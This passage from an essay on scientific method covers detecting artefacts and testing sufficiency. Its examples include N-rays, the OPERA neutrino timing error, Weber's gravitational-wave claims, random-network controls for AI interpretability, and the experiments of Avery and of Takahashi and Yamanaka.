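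Without its prism, the apparatus was a null system, since nothing in it could produce a spectrum. The trick worked only because Blondlot didn't know the prism was gone. If he had known, he would have expected to see no spectrum and might well have seen none.

Wood's visit showed that the observers in Nancy would report N-rays whether or not they were there, though it did not strictly prove that N-rays do not exist. A positive result was about as likely without the effect as with it, so each one multiplied the odds that the effect was real by about 1, and 300 such papers would leave those odds where they started. Most of those papers also relied on the same method, in which someone hoping to see the effect looked at a faint light.

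Blondlot also had photographs, which recorded the light correctly, but the experimenter could still influence how much light reached the plate. Kook Science's *N ray* reprints Wood's letter to *Nature* explaining how. The experimenter moved the plate by hand and knew which side should come out brighter, so he might unconsciously expose that side for a fraction of a second longer.

### Faster-than-light neutrinos

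The most famous artefact of recent physics had little to do with human judgement. OPERA, an experiment in an underground laboratory at Gran Sasso in Italy, detected neutrinos sent through the Earth's crust from CERN, about 730 km away. Neutrinos have so little mass that they travel at almost exactly the speed of light, and the trip took them about 2.4 milliseconds. In September 2011 the OPERA team announced that they were arriving some 60 nanoseconds (billionths of a second) sooner than light would have. Physicists generally take Einstein's theory of relativity to forbid travel faster than light.

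By November the team had refined the figure to 57.8 nanoseconds, based on 15,223 neutrinos. That was 6.2 standard errors from zero, and particle physicists usually claim a discovery at five. If the team had estimated its errors correctly, chance alone would produce such a result in fewer than one in a billion experiments.

Neutrinos detected in 1987 already gave reason to doubt OPERA's result. They came from an exploding star about 168,000 light years away, and their arrival showed that they had travelled within two parts in a billion of the speed of light. If they had been as fast as OPERA's neutrinos seemed to be, they would have arrived about four years before the light. But their energies were more than a thousand times lower than those of OPERA's neutrinos, so the 1987 observation did not rule out that only energetic neutrinos travel faster than light. The OPERA team called its result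 an anomaly and asked other physicists to look for mistakes.

One possible source of error was the way the team matched neutrinos to their starting times. CERN made the neutrinos in bursts lasting 10.5 microseconds, about 180 times as long as the discrepancy, so the team couldn't tell when any particular neutrino had started. Instead, they recorded the shape of each burst and worked out which shift in time made the arrivals fit it best. To test this method, CERN sent much shorter pulses of about 3 nanoseconds, which let the team time each neutrino separately. Twenty neutrinos arrived an average of 62.1 nanoseconds early. This was good evidence that the matching was sound, but both measurements used the same clock, so their agreement couldn't show whether the clock was right.

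*Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the OPERA detector* (Adam, Agafonova and colleagues, 2011), which the team revised after finding the fault, explains what had gone wrong. A GPS receiver on the surface sent a time signal down 8.3 km of optical fibre to the detector's master clock. The team measured the signal's delay as 40,996 nanoseconds in 2006 and got the same result with a portable atomic clock in 2007, but in December 2011 the delay was 73.2 nanoseconds longer. An optical cable was not properly connected, so less light reached the circuit at its end, and the circuit responded late. This put the underground clock about 73 nanoseconds behind, so the detector recorded every neutrino as arriving too early.

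The bad connection added 73 nanoseconds, more than the discrepancy of 58, so correcting for it alone would have made the neutrinos about 15 nanoseconds late. But the master clock's oscillator was also running fast, by 0.124 parts per million, which made flight times look longer and offset part of the cable's effect. In February 2012, CERN announced both possible faults and said that they would change the result in opposite directions (*CERN issues statement about OPERA neutrino result*, Physics Today, 2012). With both corrections, the neutrinos arrived 6.5 nanoseconds early, with a statistical uncertainty of 7.4 and a systematic uncertainty of about 8, which is consistent with the speed of light.

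The team still had to show that the cable had been loose while OPERA was collecting the neutrino data. It used muons, particles that cosmic rays produce, that crossed OPERA horizontally and then passed through another detector, LVD, about 160 metres away. *Determination of a time-shift in the OPERA set-up* (2012) reports 306 of these muons over about 1,200 days of observation. The measured time between the two detectors jumped by 73 ± 9 nanoseconds in about August 2008 and dropped back in December 2011, when technicians fixed the connection. The check needed no neutrinos and, as the full title of *Time-Shift in the OPERA set-up* (2012) states, did not depend on the distance to CERN, so a surveying error could not have affected it.

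Other detectors at Gran Sasso then timed the neutrinos directly. ICARUS measured seven from the short pulses of 2011 and found no sign that they had travelled faster than light. In CERN's *ICARUS experiment at Gran Sasso laboratory reports new measurement* (2012), the research director Sergio Bertolucci said that the evidence was starting to suggest "an artefact of the measurement". In May 2012 four detectors timed neutrinos from the same beam. Strassler (2012), in *End of the OPERA Story*, gives the preliminary differences from the expected arrival time: 2.7 nanoseconds for Borexino, 5.1 for ICARUS, 2.9 for LVD and 1.6 for OPERA with its cable repaired. None differed from zero by more than its uncertainty, and CERN's *OPERA experiment reports anomaly in flight time of neutrinos* attributes the original result to the faulty fibre-optic system. An error at CERN could have affected all four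 detectors, but in June MINOS, an American experiment with its own beam, also announced a preliminary result consistent with the speed of light.

The OPERA team's stated uncertainty covered every source of error that it knew about, but no standard error can include a fault that nobody suspects. Positive controls have a similar limit, because they test only the parts of the procedure that they pass through. In the revised paper, Adam and colleagues describe simulating 100 sets of data with a false shift built in, and their analysis recovered the shift to within 0.3 nanoseconds. This showed that the analysis worked, but the simulated data never went through the fibre, so the test would have succeeded even with the cable loose.

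Physicists found the fault without a theory of why neutrinos might travel faster than light. They did need a theory of how the clock worked, which in Lakatos's terms is an interpretative theory rather than an explanatory one.

### The experimenter's regress

OPERA's critics knew how a clock should behave and how fast light travels. Judging an instrument is harder when nobody has ever detected what it is supposed to detect.

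In the 1960s Joseph Weber, a physicist at the University of Maryland, built detectors for gravitational waves, the ripples in space that relativity predicts when massive bodies accelerate. Each was an aluminium bar weighing more than a tonne, fitted with sensors for tiny vibrations. Heat alone makes a bar vibrate, so Weber installed another near Chicago, about 1,000 km away, and looked for jumps in vibration that occurred in both bars at the same time. To find out how often this would happen by chance, he shifted one record in time relative to the other and counted again, since a passing wave could not produce coincidences between misaligned records. In 1969 he reported more coincidences with the records aligned than with them shifted. By the mid-1970s several other groups had built their own detectors and found no sign of the waves.

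The sociologist Harry Collins, who interviewed many of the physicists involved, argued in *Changing Order* (1985) that these failures could not settle the matter by themselves. His argument goes in a circle because, he thinks, the physicists' reasoning had to:

1. To know whether waves strong enough to detect are reaching the Earth, we need a good detector.
2. To know whether a detector is good, we have to see whether it gives the right result.
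3. To know which result is right, we have to know whether such waves are reaching the Earth.

Collins called this the experimenter's regress. The regress causes no trouble in familiar experiments, because people already know the correct result. A student at sea level who finds that water boils at 85 °C has made a mistake. With a new effect, each side can blame the other's instrument. Weber could say that his critics' detectors were not sensitive enough, much as the defenders of ego depletion said that the letter task had not depleted anyone. Collins concluded that evidence and logic alone could not settle the dispute, and that the physicists ended it partly by persuasion and negotiation.

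Allan Franklin, a physicist and historian of science, replied in *How to Avoid the Experimenters' Regress* (1994) that researchers can judge a detector without first knowing whether the effect exists. Weber's critics calibrated their detectors by feeding pulses of known energy into the bars and checking that they could detect them. Their method of analysis was better at finding these pulses than Weber's. Weber answered that real gravitational waves might not look like the injected pulses, so his method could still be better at finding them. Collins had this kind of reply in mind. But critics also analysed their own data with Weber's method and still found no excess of coincidences.

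Independent checks on Weber's own results weakened his claim even more. He reported coincidences between his detector and one that David Douglass ran at the University of Rochester, but he had misunderstood how times were recorded in Douglass's data, and the stretches he compared were about four hours apart. No gravitational wave could have produced those coincidences. Weber had accidentally tested his procedure on a null system, and it still gave a positive result. Douglass also found an error in Weber's computer program that generated false coincidences.

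Franklin has the stronger argument in this case. A method that finds gravitational waves in mismatched records is clearly unreliable, even if nobody knows whether the waves exist. Collins is still right that calibration assumes the injected signal resembles the real one closely enough. Physicists can defend that assumption when they have a theory of the signal. Before the mechanism is known, they may have to guess what to inject, which makes a positive control harder to design. A null system avoids this problem because building one only requires knowing what would make the effect impossible.

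Later physicists used injected signals to test themselves as well as their equipment. LIGO, a pair of much more sensitive detectors in the United States, worked with a European partner, Virgo. In September 2010 a few members of the two teams secretly added a false signal to the data. Their colleagues found it and drafted a paper announcing a discovery before learning, in March 2011, that it was a test. In September 2015 LIGO detected a real gravitational wave. This showed that the waves exist, but it did not vindicate Weber's claim to have found them, because the wave was far too weak for his bars to have registered.

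### A dead salmon and a random network

In 2009 Craig Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it to judge what the people were feeling. Using a type of analysis common at the time, they found spots in the salmon's brain where activity seemed to vary with the task.

A brain scanner divides the brain into thousands of small volumes, and the analysis tests each one for activity. If the threshold lets through one in a thousand by chance, about ten of 10,000 volumes will pass even if the brain is doing nothing. A correction for multiple comparisons removes these false positives. Researchers could have worked this out on paper, but scanning a dead fish made the problem hard to ignore, because nobody could suggest that the apparent activity in its brain was real.

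Méloux and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, argue that interpretability research has the same problem in a form that is harder to fix. For their null system they took BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, and replaced its trained weights with random ones, so that the network had learned nothing. They ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it and looked for activity that varied with whether the review was favourable. Many of the correlations passed the 5% threshold, and a probe trained on the activations could tell favourable reviews from unfavourable ones better than chance.

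The correlations are chance findings, like the salmon result, and a correction for multiple comparisons would remove them. The probe's success isn't due to chance. Random weights scramble the words of a sentence but do not erase them, so a review containing "dreadful" still produces different activations from one containing "delightful", and a probe can learn to use the difference. That difference comes from the words themselves, and the network has done nothing to work out what the reviewer thought. The probe's accuracy is therefore evidence that a trained network has learned about sentiment only if it is higher than a probe achieves on an untrained network, not just higher than chance.

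Other methods also give plausible results on random networks. In 2018 Adebayo and colleagues found that saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a network's answer, could look much the same after they had randomised the network's weights. Sparse autoencoders describe each set of activations as a combination of a few directions from a large learned list, in the hope that each direction stands for something a person can recognise. In 2025 Heap and colleagues found apparently recognisable directions even in randomly initialised models. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) examines whether sparse autoencoders beat random baselines.

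Méloux and colleagues turn the comparison into a test. The researcher applies a method to the trained network and records a score T, such as a probe's accuracy. The researcher then makes B copies with the same architecture and random weights, applies the same method to each, and counts how many score at least as high as T. If k of them do, the p-value is

p = (1 + k)/(B + 1).

When a trained network is compared with 100 random ones, its result is significant at the 5% level only if at most four of the random networks match or beat it. If none do, p is 1/101, just under 1%. Twenty random networks are enough for the smallest possible p-value to fall below 5%.

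They tried this on BERT with 1,000 film-review sentences. Probes on every layer of the trained model beat guessing by a wide margin, but no layer was statistically distinguishable from the random networks, although the later layers seemed to be starting to outperform them. This probe, on this task, could not separate what the model had learned from what was already in the words, so the result does not show that BERT had learned nothing about sentiment. A task that a probe cannot solve from the words alone would be a better test. When they trained probes to identify parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs, the middle layers did beat the random networks, but by much less than they beat a simple baseline.

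What the test shows depends on which parts of the model the researcher randomises. In another experiment, the researchers tested whether a probe could read the latitude and longitude of places from the activations for their names in Pythia-160m, a small open language model. This time they kept the trained embeddings, the lists of numbers that stand for each piece of text before the first layer, and randomised only the layers above. The embeddings alone accounted for about 45% of the variation in location, and the figure fell to about 38% after the last random layer. The trained model's final layers did clearly better than the random ones, so the trained layers add to what the embeddings already contain. If the researchers had randomised the embeddings too, they could not have told whether the trained model's advantage came from its embeddings or its layers. Shuffling the labels or using a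 partly trained model would test something different.

Méloux and colleagues call avoiding dead-salmon results "a low bar". A trained network differs from a random one in many ways, so a method can distinguish the two and still give a wrong explanation. Testing on random networks also cannot show that a method would find a mechanism if there were one. That requires a positive control, such as a network in which the researchers have planted a mechanism. Collins's worry then applies, because the planted mechanism may not resemble the ones that training produces.

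They also show with a very small example that several explanations can fit equally well. An input X is either 0 or 1. Two components, A and B, each copy it, and the output is 1 if either of them is 1. If a researcher sets B to 0, A alone still gives the right output for every input, and the same is true of B with A set to 0. So a circuit containing only A, only B or both reproduces the behaviour perfectly. A comparison with random networks could confirm that the behaviour is not due to chance, but it would not help to choose among the three circuits.

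Other interventions can rule out each circuit. When the input is 0 and the researcher forces A to 1, the network's output changes to 1, but the circuit containing only B wrongly predicts that it will stay at 0. Forcing B to 1 rules out the circuit containing only A in the same way. The right interventions are obvious here because there are only two components, but in a large network researchers usually don't know in advance which ones to try.

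## Showing that a factor is enough to produce the effect

A team that has ruled out chance and artefacts knows that its two conditions produce different outcomes, but it may not know which part of the treatment is responsible. If a plant extract lowers blood pressure, for example, only one of its several hundred compounds may matter. Researchers can test whether a compound is sufficient by adding it where the effect is absent and seeing whether the effect appears. They can test whether it is necessary by removing it where the effect is present and seeing whether the effect disappears.

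### Adding a factor and taking it away

A factor can pass either test and fail the other. Suppose a doorbell has one button at the front door and one at the back. Pressing the front button is sufficient because it rings the bell when nobody touches the back one. But it is not necessary, because if someone is also holding down the back button, letting go of the front one does not stop the ringing. By contrast, the customer's key is necessary but not sufficient to open a bank deposit box that also requires the bank's key.

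| Factors present | Doorbell (either button works) | Deposit box (both keys needed) |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | silent | shut |
| A only | rings | shut |
| B only | rings | shut |
| A and B | rings | open |

We test whether A is sufficient by comparing "A only" with "neither", and whether it is necessary by comparing "A and B" with "B only". The two comparisons have no condition in common, so we cannot infer the result of one from the other.

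Researchers can overlook a real cause if they forget that a factor can be sufficient without being necessary. *From Engrams to Pathologies of the Brain* discusses the dentate gyrus, a brain region that turned out to be enough to bring a memory back when activated, even though several studies had found that animals could recall a memory without it. Anyone who relied on those studies would have had little reason to try activating the region.

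### Causes as parts of a combination

Most of the things we call causes are, strictly speaking, neither necessary nor sufficient for their effects. John Mackie's example in *Causes and Conditions* (1965) is a house fire that experts blame on a short circuit. The short circuit was not necessary, because an overturned stove could also have burned the house down. It was not sufficient either, because the house would not have caught fire without flammable material nearby or with a working sprinkler. But the short circuit, the flammable material and the lack of a working sprinkler were together enough to start the fire, and the other two would not have been enough without the short circuit.

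Mackie called a short circuit that causes a house fire an INUS condition, an insufficient but necessary part of an unnecessary but sufficient condition. Suppose that a house burns down whenever there is flammable material, no working sprinkler, and either a short circuit or an overturned stove. The short circuit and the overturned stove are then both INUS conditions of the fire.

Epidemiologists have a similar model. In *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology*, Rothman and Greenland (2005) define a sufficient cause as a complete causal mechanism, the smallest set of conditions and events that inevitably produces a disease. They call each member of the set a component cause. For example, people think of a switch as what turns on a light because it is usually the last thing to change, but the light also needs power, sound wiring and a working bulb. Smoking is likewise only a component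 cause of lung cancer, because not every smoker gets the disease. Smokers who do get it must differ from those who don't in some other way, perhaps in their genes or earlier experiences.

Rothman and Greenland add that most, and sometimes all, of the components of a biological effect's sufficient causes are unknown. If a sufficient cause is a complete mechanism, nobody can list its components before the mechanism is known. An experimenter who calls a factor sufficient at that stage must therefore be making a more limited claim. Let X be the factor and B the background, meaning everything else present in the experiment. The experimenter has observed that B alone does not produce the effect and that B with X does. This comparison is sound even if nobody knows what B contains, provided B is the same both times. But it shows only that X is sufficient given B, and B may include something nobody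 has noticed.

Two people can observe the same effect correctly and still reach different conclusions about its cause. Rothman and Greenland repeat an old example about chickens that develop yellow legs only if they have certain genes and eat yellow corn. A farmer who feeds yellow corn to several strains sees only one strain develop yellow legs, and concludes that the trait is genetic. Another farmer keeps only that strain, feeds some birds yellow corn and others white, and concludes that the trait comes from the diet. Each farmer has found a factor that is sufficient given the conditions in his own flock, and errs only in leaving those conditions out of his conclusion.

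The background also affects how strong a cause appears to be. Suppose a chemical gives a rash to everyone with a certain gene variant and to nobody else. It will affect 30% of the people in a town where 30% carry the variant, but only 3% in a town where 3% do, although the mechanism is the same in both.

### How much of the effect a factor accounts for

In the earlier example of a painkiller, blocking one enzyme was enough to relieve pain but accounted for only 40% of the drug's effect. That percentage is the share recovered, the part of the full effect that appears when only the proposed factor is at work:

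share recovered = (outcome with the factor alone − baseline) / (full outcome − baseline)

Suppose a field yields 4 tonnes of maize per hectare without fertiliser, 9 tonnes with a fertiliser that contains several nutrients, and 7 tonnes with nitrogen alone. Nitrogen alone then recovers (7 − 4)/(9 − 4), or 60%, of the gain from the full fertiliser, leaving 40% unexplained. Both percentages depend on the baseline, which might be bare soil or soil that still holds some of last year's fertiliser.

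Suppose that magnesium alone raises the yield from 4.0 to 4.1 tonnes. A trial with enough fields would show beyond reasonable doubt that magnesium changes the yield. But the share recovered is only 2%, so it would be wrong to conclude that magnesium explains how the fertiliser works. The trial's p-value measures how surprising the difference would be if magnesium did nothing, not how much of the fertiliser's effect comes from magnesium.

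When causes work together, adding a factor and removing it also give different shares. Rothman and Greenland illustrate this with invented rates of head and neck cancer:

| | Does not drink alcohol | Drinks alcohol |
|---|---|---|
| Does not smoke | 1 | 3 |
| Smokes | 4 | 12 |

Smoking alone adds 3 cases per 100,000 people per year to the baseline of 1, drinking alone adds 2, and doing both adds 11. Of those 11 cases, smoking alone accounts for 27% and drinking alone for 18%. The other 6 cases, or 55%, appear only when people do both.

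If we start with people who both smoke and drink, each factor looks much more important. Without smoking, their rate would fall from 12 to 3, so smoking is responsible for 75% of their cases. Without drinking, it would fall from 12 to 4, so drinking is responsible for 67%. These shares add up to 142% because many of the cases need both causes, so removing either one would prevent them.

Such percentages can add up to more than 100, because one case of a disease can have several causes. In the 1970s, scientists at the US National Institutes of Health suggested that exposures at work were responsible for as much as 40% of cancer. Some critics subtracted the percentages due to smoking, diet, alcohol and other causes from 100, and replied that much less than 40% was left. The estimate may well have been too high, but this was not a good reason to reject it.

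### Avery, MacLeod and McCarty: DNA

In 1928 the British bacteriologist Frederick Griffith injected mice with two forms of pneumococcus, a bacterium that causes pneumonia. One form was alive but harmless, because it lacked the sugar capsule that protects the bacterium from the immune system. The other had a capsule, but Griffith had killed it with heat. Many of the mice died, and their blood contained living bacteria with the same type of capsule as the dead ones. Other laboratories confirmed the effect, and researchers at the Rockefeller Institute in New York reproduced it in a test tube, first with dead bacteria and then with a liquid extract from them. Something in the extract could permanently change one type of bacterium into another, but the extract contained proteins, sugars and the nucleic acids RNA and DNA. Many biologists expected the active substance to be a protein, because proteins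 vary enormously and DNA seemed too simple.

Oswald Avery, a bacteriologist at the institute, set out to identify it. According to Cobb (2016), in *A Speculative History of DNA*, the work took nearly a decade. Some of that time went into finding a dependable test, because the extract worked on some days and not on others. *The Transformation Experiment of Frederick Griffith I* explains that the researchers needed such a test before they could purify anything. Without one, they could not have told whether a purification step had removed the active substance or the bacteria had failed to respond that day.

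Avery, MacLeod and McCarty described the result in *Studies on the Chemical Nature of the Substance Inducing Transformation* (1944). They grew bacteria with a type III capsule in batches of up to 75 litres, killed them with heat, washed them and extracted their contents. They removed protein by shaking the extract with chloroform, and digested the capsule's sugars with an enzyme. Then they added alcohol drop by drop until the active material came out of solution as fibres that wound around the stirring rod. A full batch yielded only 10 to 25 milligrams.

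They tested the fibres on harmless bacteria descended from a type II strain. Bacteria without capsules clump and sink, leaving the broth clear, while transformed ones cloud it. As little as 0.003 micrograms of the purified material, which they calculated to be one part in 600 million, transformed the bacteria in some tubes. Tubes without it never clouded. The new capsules were type III, so the bacteria had not simply recovered their old type II capsules.

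These results showed that the purified material was sufficient, given the other contents of the tube. To show that DNA was the active part, Avery and colleagues used enzymes to remove one kind of molecule at a time. Two enzymes that digest proteins and one that digests RNA did not affect the activity. The team had no pure enzyme that digests DNA, so they tried crude preparations from animal tissues and blood serum. Only the preparations that also broke down known samples of DNA destroyed the activity.

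But a crude preparation contains many enzymes, and one other than the DNA-digesting enzyme might have destroyed the transforming activity. The researchers therefore looked for conditions that would affect the DNA-digesting enzyme differently from the others. Heating dog serum to 60 °C stopped it from breaking down DNA and from destroying the transforming activity. Rabbit serum lost both abilities only at 65 °C. Another enzyme showed the opposite pattern, as 60 °C almost disabled it in rabbit serum but barely affected it in dog serum. Fluoride also blocked both the breakdown of DNA and the loss of transforming activity.

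The obvious objection was that a trace of protein left in the fibres might cause the whole effect. Avery and colleagues raised it themselves, writing that the activity might be due to "minute amounts of some other substance". The most prominent critic was Alfred Mirsky, a colleague at the institute who had supplied some of the DNA for the enzyme tests. He argued that the standard tests could miss 1 or 2% of protein. The material's potency strengthened the objection, because a substance that works at one part in 600 million could itself be a trace impurity. If only 1% of the smallest effective dose was protein, that dose would still contain several hundred million protein molecules.

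The chemical analysis could not rule out a small amount of protein. Avery and colleagues measured the ratio of nitrogen to phosphorus in four preparations and found values from 1.58 to 1.75, close to the 1.69 expected for pure DNA. Protein is about 16% nitrogen and has almost no phosphorus, so a large amount of it would have raised the ratio noticeably. But 1% would have raised it only to about 1.71, well within the spread of their measurements. The enzyme tests could not rule it out either, because some proteins resist the enzymes they used.

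Two other observations were stronger evidence against a contaminant. Purification removed nearly all the detectable protein and sugar, but the fibres kept most of the crude extract's activity. If a protein had been responsible, removing protein should have removed activity. When the researchers spun the material at high speed, the activity sank at the same rate as the DNA, so a separate molecule of a very different size could not have caused it.

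Later work reduced the room for doubt. McCarty purified deoxyribonuclease, the enzyme that digests DNA, and in 1946 he and Avery reported that it destroyed the transforming activity. Around 1949 Rollin Hotchkiss, also at Rockefeller, reduced the possible protein content of the DNA preparations to about 0.02%. Most biologists still hesitated to accept the conclusion, according to *Horizontal Gene Transfer among Bacteria and Its Role in Biological Evolution*. Many changed their minds after 1952, when Alfred Hershey and Martha Chase used radioactive labels to show that a virus infects bacteria mainly by putting its DNA into them. Their separation was much less clean than Avery's, since about a fifth of the virus's protein stayed with the bacteria. But they used a different organism and a different method, so a contaminant in Avery's fibres could not explain their result.

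DNA was not sufficient in Rothman and Greenland's sense. The test worked only if the broth contained serum or a similar body fluid, and some serums failed even when they had the right antibodies and no active enzyme to destroy the DNA. Avery and colleagues concluded that serum must supply another, unidentified factor. They had to try each batch of serum to find out whether it would work. The result also depended on the bacteria, since only one of the four variants they isolated from the same harmless culture responded to the extract. DNA was sufficient only under these conditions, and Avery's group had identified only some of them.

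Avery, MacLeod and McCarty knew even less about the mechanism, and called any interpretation of it "purely theoretical". Griffith had suggested that the dead bacteria supplied a protein that the living ones used to make a capsule, while others compared the active substance to a gene or a virus. Nobody could explain how DNA, which is chemically unlike the capsule, determined which capsule the bacteria made. Nor had anyone measured what proportion of the bacteria changed, so the share recovered could not be calculated for the cells. But the experiment narrowed the search considerably, because the transformed bacteria yielded far more of the active substance than the experimenters had put in. Any account of the mechanism therefore had to explain how a cell copies DNA.

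### Takahashi and Yamanaka: four genes

Cells in an early embryo can develop into any tissue of the body, an ability called pluripotency. Specialised cells, such as skin cells, have lost it. By 2006 researchers could restore it by moving a specialised cell's nucleus into an egg or by fusing the cell with an embryonic stem cell. Eggs and embryonic stem cells therefore contained something that was enough to restore pluripotency, but nobody knew what it was.

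In *Induction of Pluripotent Stem Cells from Mouse Embryonic and Adult Fibroblast Cultures*, Takahashi and Yamanaka (2006) guessed that the genes that keep stem cells pluripotent might also make other cells pluripotent. They used viruses to insert 24 candidate genes into mouse fibroblasts, a common type of connective-tissue cell. To spot success quickly, they used mice in which a drug-resistance gene was attached to *Fbx15*, a gene that is active in stem cells but not in fibroblasts. When they added the drug, only cells that had switched on *Fbx15* survived and grew into colonies.

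No single gene produced a colony. All 24 together produced 22 colonies, and about half of those that the team grew further looked like stem cells. The team then left out one gene at a time. For ten of the genes, leaving out any one meant that no colonies had appeared after ten days and fewer than usual had appeared after sixteen. These ten alone produced more colonies resembling stem cells than all 24 had, so by that measure they recovered over 100% of the effect. This can happen when something in the full mixture interferes.

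When the team repeated the process with the ten genes, only *Oct3/4*, *Sox2*, *Klf4* and *c-Myc* still seemed to matter. Leaving out any of the other six made no significant difference, although removing the same genes from the set of 24 had delayed or reduced the colonies. So whether a gene seemed necessary depended on which others were present.

| Genes added | Colonies that survived the drug | What happened to them |
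|---|---|---|
| Any one of the 24 | none | |
| Any two of the four | none | |
| *Oct3/4*, *Sox2*, *c-Myc* | 1 | did not survive in culture |
| *Klf4*, *Sox2*, *c-Myc* | 1 | did not survive in culture |
| *Oct3/4*, *Klf4*, *Sox2* | 36 | flat, unlike stem cells |
| *Oct3/4*, *Klf4*, *c-Myc* | 54 | grew, but did not become pluripotent |
| All four | about as many as with the ten | most of the lines tested were pluripotent |

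The combination without *Sox2* shows why a claim of sufficiency has to specify what the factors are sufficient for. The other three genes were enough to switch on *Fbx15* and make cells resistant to the drug. But when Takahashi and Yamanaka injected these cells into mice, the cells formed tumours made only of unspecialised cells. Several lines made with all four genes formed tumours containing nerve tissue, cartilage and other tissues, which showed that those lines were pluripotent. If the team had counted only surviving colonies, it might have concluded that three genes were enough to make cells pluripotent.

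The 2006 paper called even the four-gene cells "similar, but not identical" to embryonic stem cells. When the team put some of these cells into early embryos, the cells contributed to the tissues of a few embryos, but none of the 27 pups born contained any. In 2007 Yamanaka's group used the same four genes but selected cells by the activity of a different gene, *Nanog*, and those cells did contribute to adult mice. The 2006 result was therefore incomplete partly because of how the team had selected its cells.

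*Nanog* had been one of the 24 candidates, and Takahashi and Yamanaka were surprised that they could leave it out. The converted cells had switched on their own copies of the gene, so the experiment showed that researchers did not have to add *Nanog*, not that a cell can become pluripotent without it.

The most puzzling result was that, in early experiments of this kind, fewer than one treated cell in a hundred became pluripotent, and often fewer than one in a thousand. The four genes were still sufficient in the sense used here, because colonies appeared only when they were added. But a sufficient cause in Rothman and Greenland's model inevitably produces its effect, and the four genes did not.

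The computer scientist Judea Pearl defined a quantity that helps here, and *Causal attribution from retrospective data in Canada's woodland caribou system* explains how to use it. The probability of sufficiency, PS, is the probability that a case that had neither the factor nor the outcome would have had the outcome if someone had added the factor. Let p₁ be the proportion of cells that convert with the genes and p₀ the proportion that convert without them. If the treated and untreated cells are otherwise alike, and the genes never prevent a conversion that would have happened anyway, then

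PS = (p₁ − p₀)/(1 − p₀).

This is the share recovered when the full outcome is the conversion of every cell. If one cell in a thousand converts with the genes and none without, PS is 0.1%. Pearl's corresponding probability of necessity, (p₁ − p₀)/p₁, is 100%, because no cell would have converted if the team had added nothing. So the four genes seldom convert a cell, but they are responsible for every colony that appears. If the full outcome is instead the effect of all ten genes, the four recover nearly all of it. Both shares are correct, but a report that gave only one would be easy to misread.

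Two explanations could account for so many failures. Perhaps the genes work only in a few unusual cells, such as rare stem cells among the fibroblasts, or cells that happened to receive the right dose of each gene. The four genes would then be only part of what is needed. Or perhaps nearly any cell can convert, but each has only a small chance of doing so in a given week. In 2009 Yamanaka called these the elite and stochastic models. That year Jacob Hanna and colleagues grew separate populations from single immune cells that carried the four genes, and after several months nearly all the populations had produced some pluripotent cells. If only one cell in a thousand had the potential to convert, nearly all the populations should have failed. This is good evidence against a small elite, at least among those cells, though it does not explain why conversion takes so long.

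The mechanism was largely unknown in 2006. Biologists knew that the four genes make transcription factors, proteins that attach to DNA and turn other genes up or down. They did not know which genes had to change their activity, in what order, or why most cells failed to reprogram. Takahashi and Yamanaka could still find the four genes because they could compare combinations without knowing what any of the genes did in a fibroblast.

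### Whether biologists should say "necessary and sufficient"

Biologists often call a gene or a group of neurons "necessary and sufficient" for some process. An editorial, Nature's *The phrase 'necessary and sufficient' blamed for flawed neuroscience* (2018), puts the number of papers that use the phrase at about 3,500 a year. It discusses Yoshihara and Yoshihara (2018), in *'Necessary and sufficient' in biology is not necessarily necessary*, who want biologists to stop. Their argument is roughly as follows:

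1. In logic, if A is necessary and sufficient for B, then A is present exactly when B is. For example, having four equal sides and four equal angles is necessary and sufficient for a polygon to be a square.
2. Genes and neurons are almost never related to a biological process in this way.
3. So biologists who use the phrase claim more than their experiments show.

Fruit flies need the gene *eyeless* to develop normal eyes. In 1995 Walter Gehring's group switched it on in the developing legs, wings and antennae of flies, and extra eyes grew there. Biologists therefore often call the gene necessary and sufficient for eye development, but Nature points out that if it really were sufficient, a retina would develop wherever the gene exists. It was sufficient in the tissues Gehring's group tested, which already contained whatever else an eye needs.

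Anderson and Sternberg (2019), in *A myopic view of "necessity and sufficiency"*, reply that geneticists use the phrase as shorthand for two experiments, one that removes a gene's function and one that adds it. The logic used to define a square does not apply, because geneticists are not defining anything. Biologists who call a gene sufficient also all understand that it needs a living organism to work.

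This answers the charge of bad logic well, but only for background conditions that everyone knows about. No reader could have taken for granted the factor in Avery's serum, because it was unidentified. The neuroscientist Grace Lindsay makes a similar point in *Claims of necessity and sufficiency are not well suited*, published in The Transmitter. When researchers trigger a behaviour by activating one brain area, they usually do not know the chemical state of the circuits between that area and the muscles. Another laboratory with a slightly different set-up may find that the same area is not sufficient. Lindsay concludes that "Sufficiency is always a conditional claim", and wants researchers to spend their time identifying the conditions.

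The Yoshiharas' best evidence that the phrase "necessary and sufficient" does harm concerns command neurons, which neuroscientists define as neurons that are both necessary and sufficient to start a behaviour. According to *An epidemic of "Necessary and Sufficient" neurons* (Neurocritic, 2018), the Yoshiharas counted only three that meet the strict standard, one each in a lobster, a sea slug and a fruit fly. The Mauthner cell, which sets off a fast escape in fish, does not qualify, because a fish without it can still escape by other means. Requiring a cause to pass both tests excludes every cause that has a backup, and here it led some neuroscientists to doubt that command neurons exist at all.

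Anderson and Sternberg concede that neuroscientists usually activate or silence a whole population of neurons, which creates another problem. If activating the population makes a mouse attack and silencing it stops an attack, some of the neurons may have started the attack while different ones were needed to carry it out. The population would then be necessary and sufficient, although no single neuron in it was both. Anderson and Sternberg suggest adding "as a population" to such claims, which solves the problem as long as researchers include the phrase.

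The Yoshiharas would replace "necessary and sufficient" with "indispensable and inducing". Anderson and Sternberg say this only exchanges one set of synonyms for another. They are right about "indispensable", which has the same difficulties as "necessary". But "inducing" seems better than "sufficient", because it does not suggest that nothing else is needed. Readers most need to know what else was present and how much of the effect appeared, though, and changing the word would not give them that information.

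Some critics object to the whole approach as well as the wording. Bizzarri, Brash and colleagues (2019), in *A call for a better understanding of causation in cell biology*, say biologists need to move beyond it to learn how to control whole living systems. Interpretability researchers Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) have a similar worry. In *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, they warn that changing how often a language model refuses requests by altering its activations does not show that one has found its mechanism for refusing.

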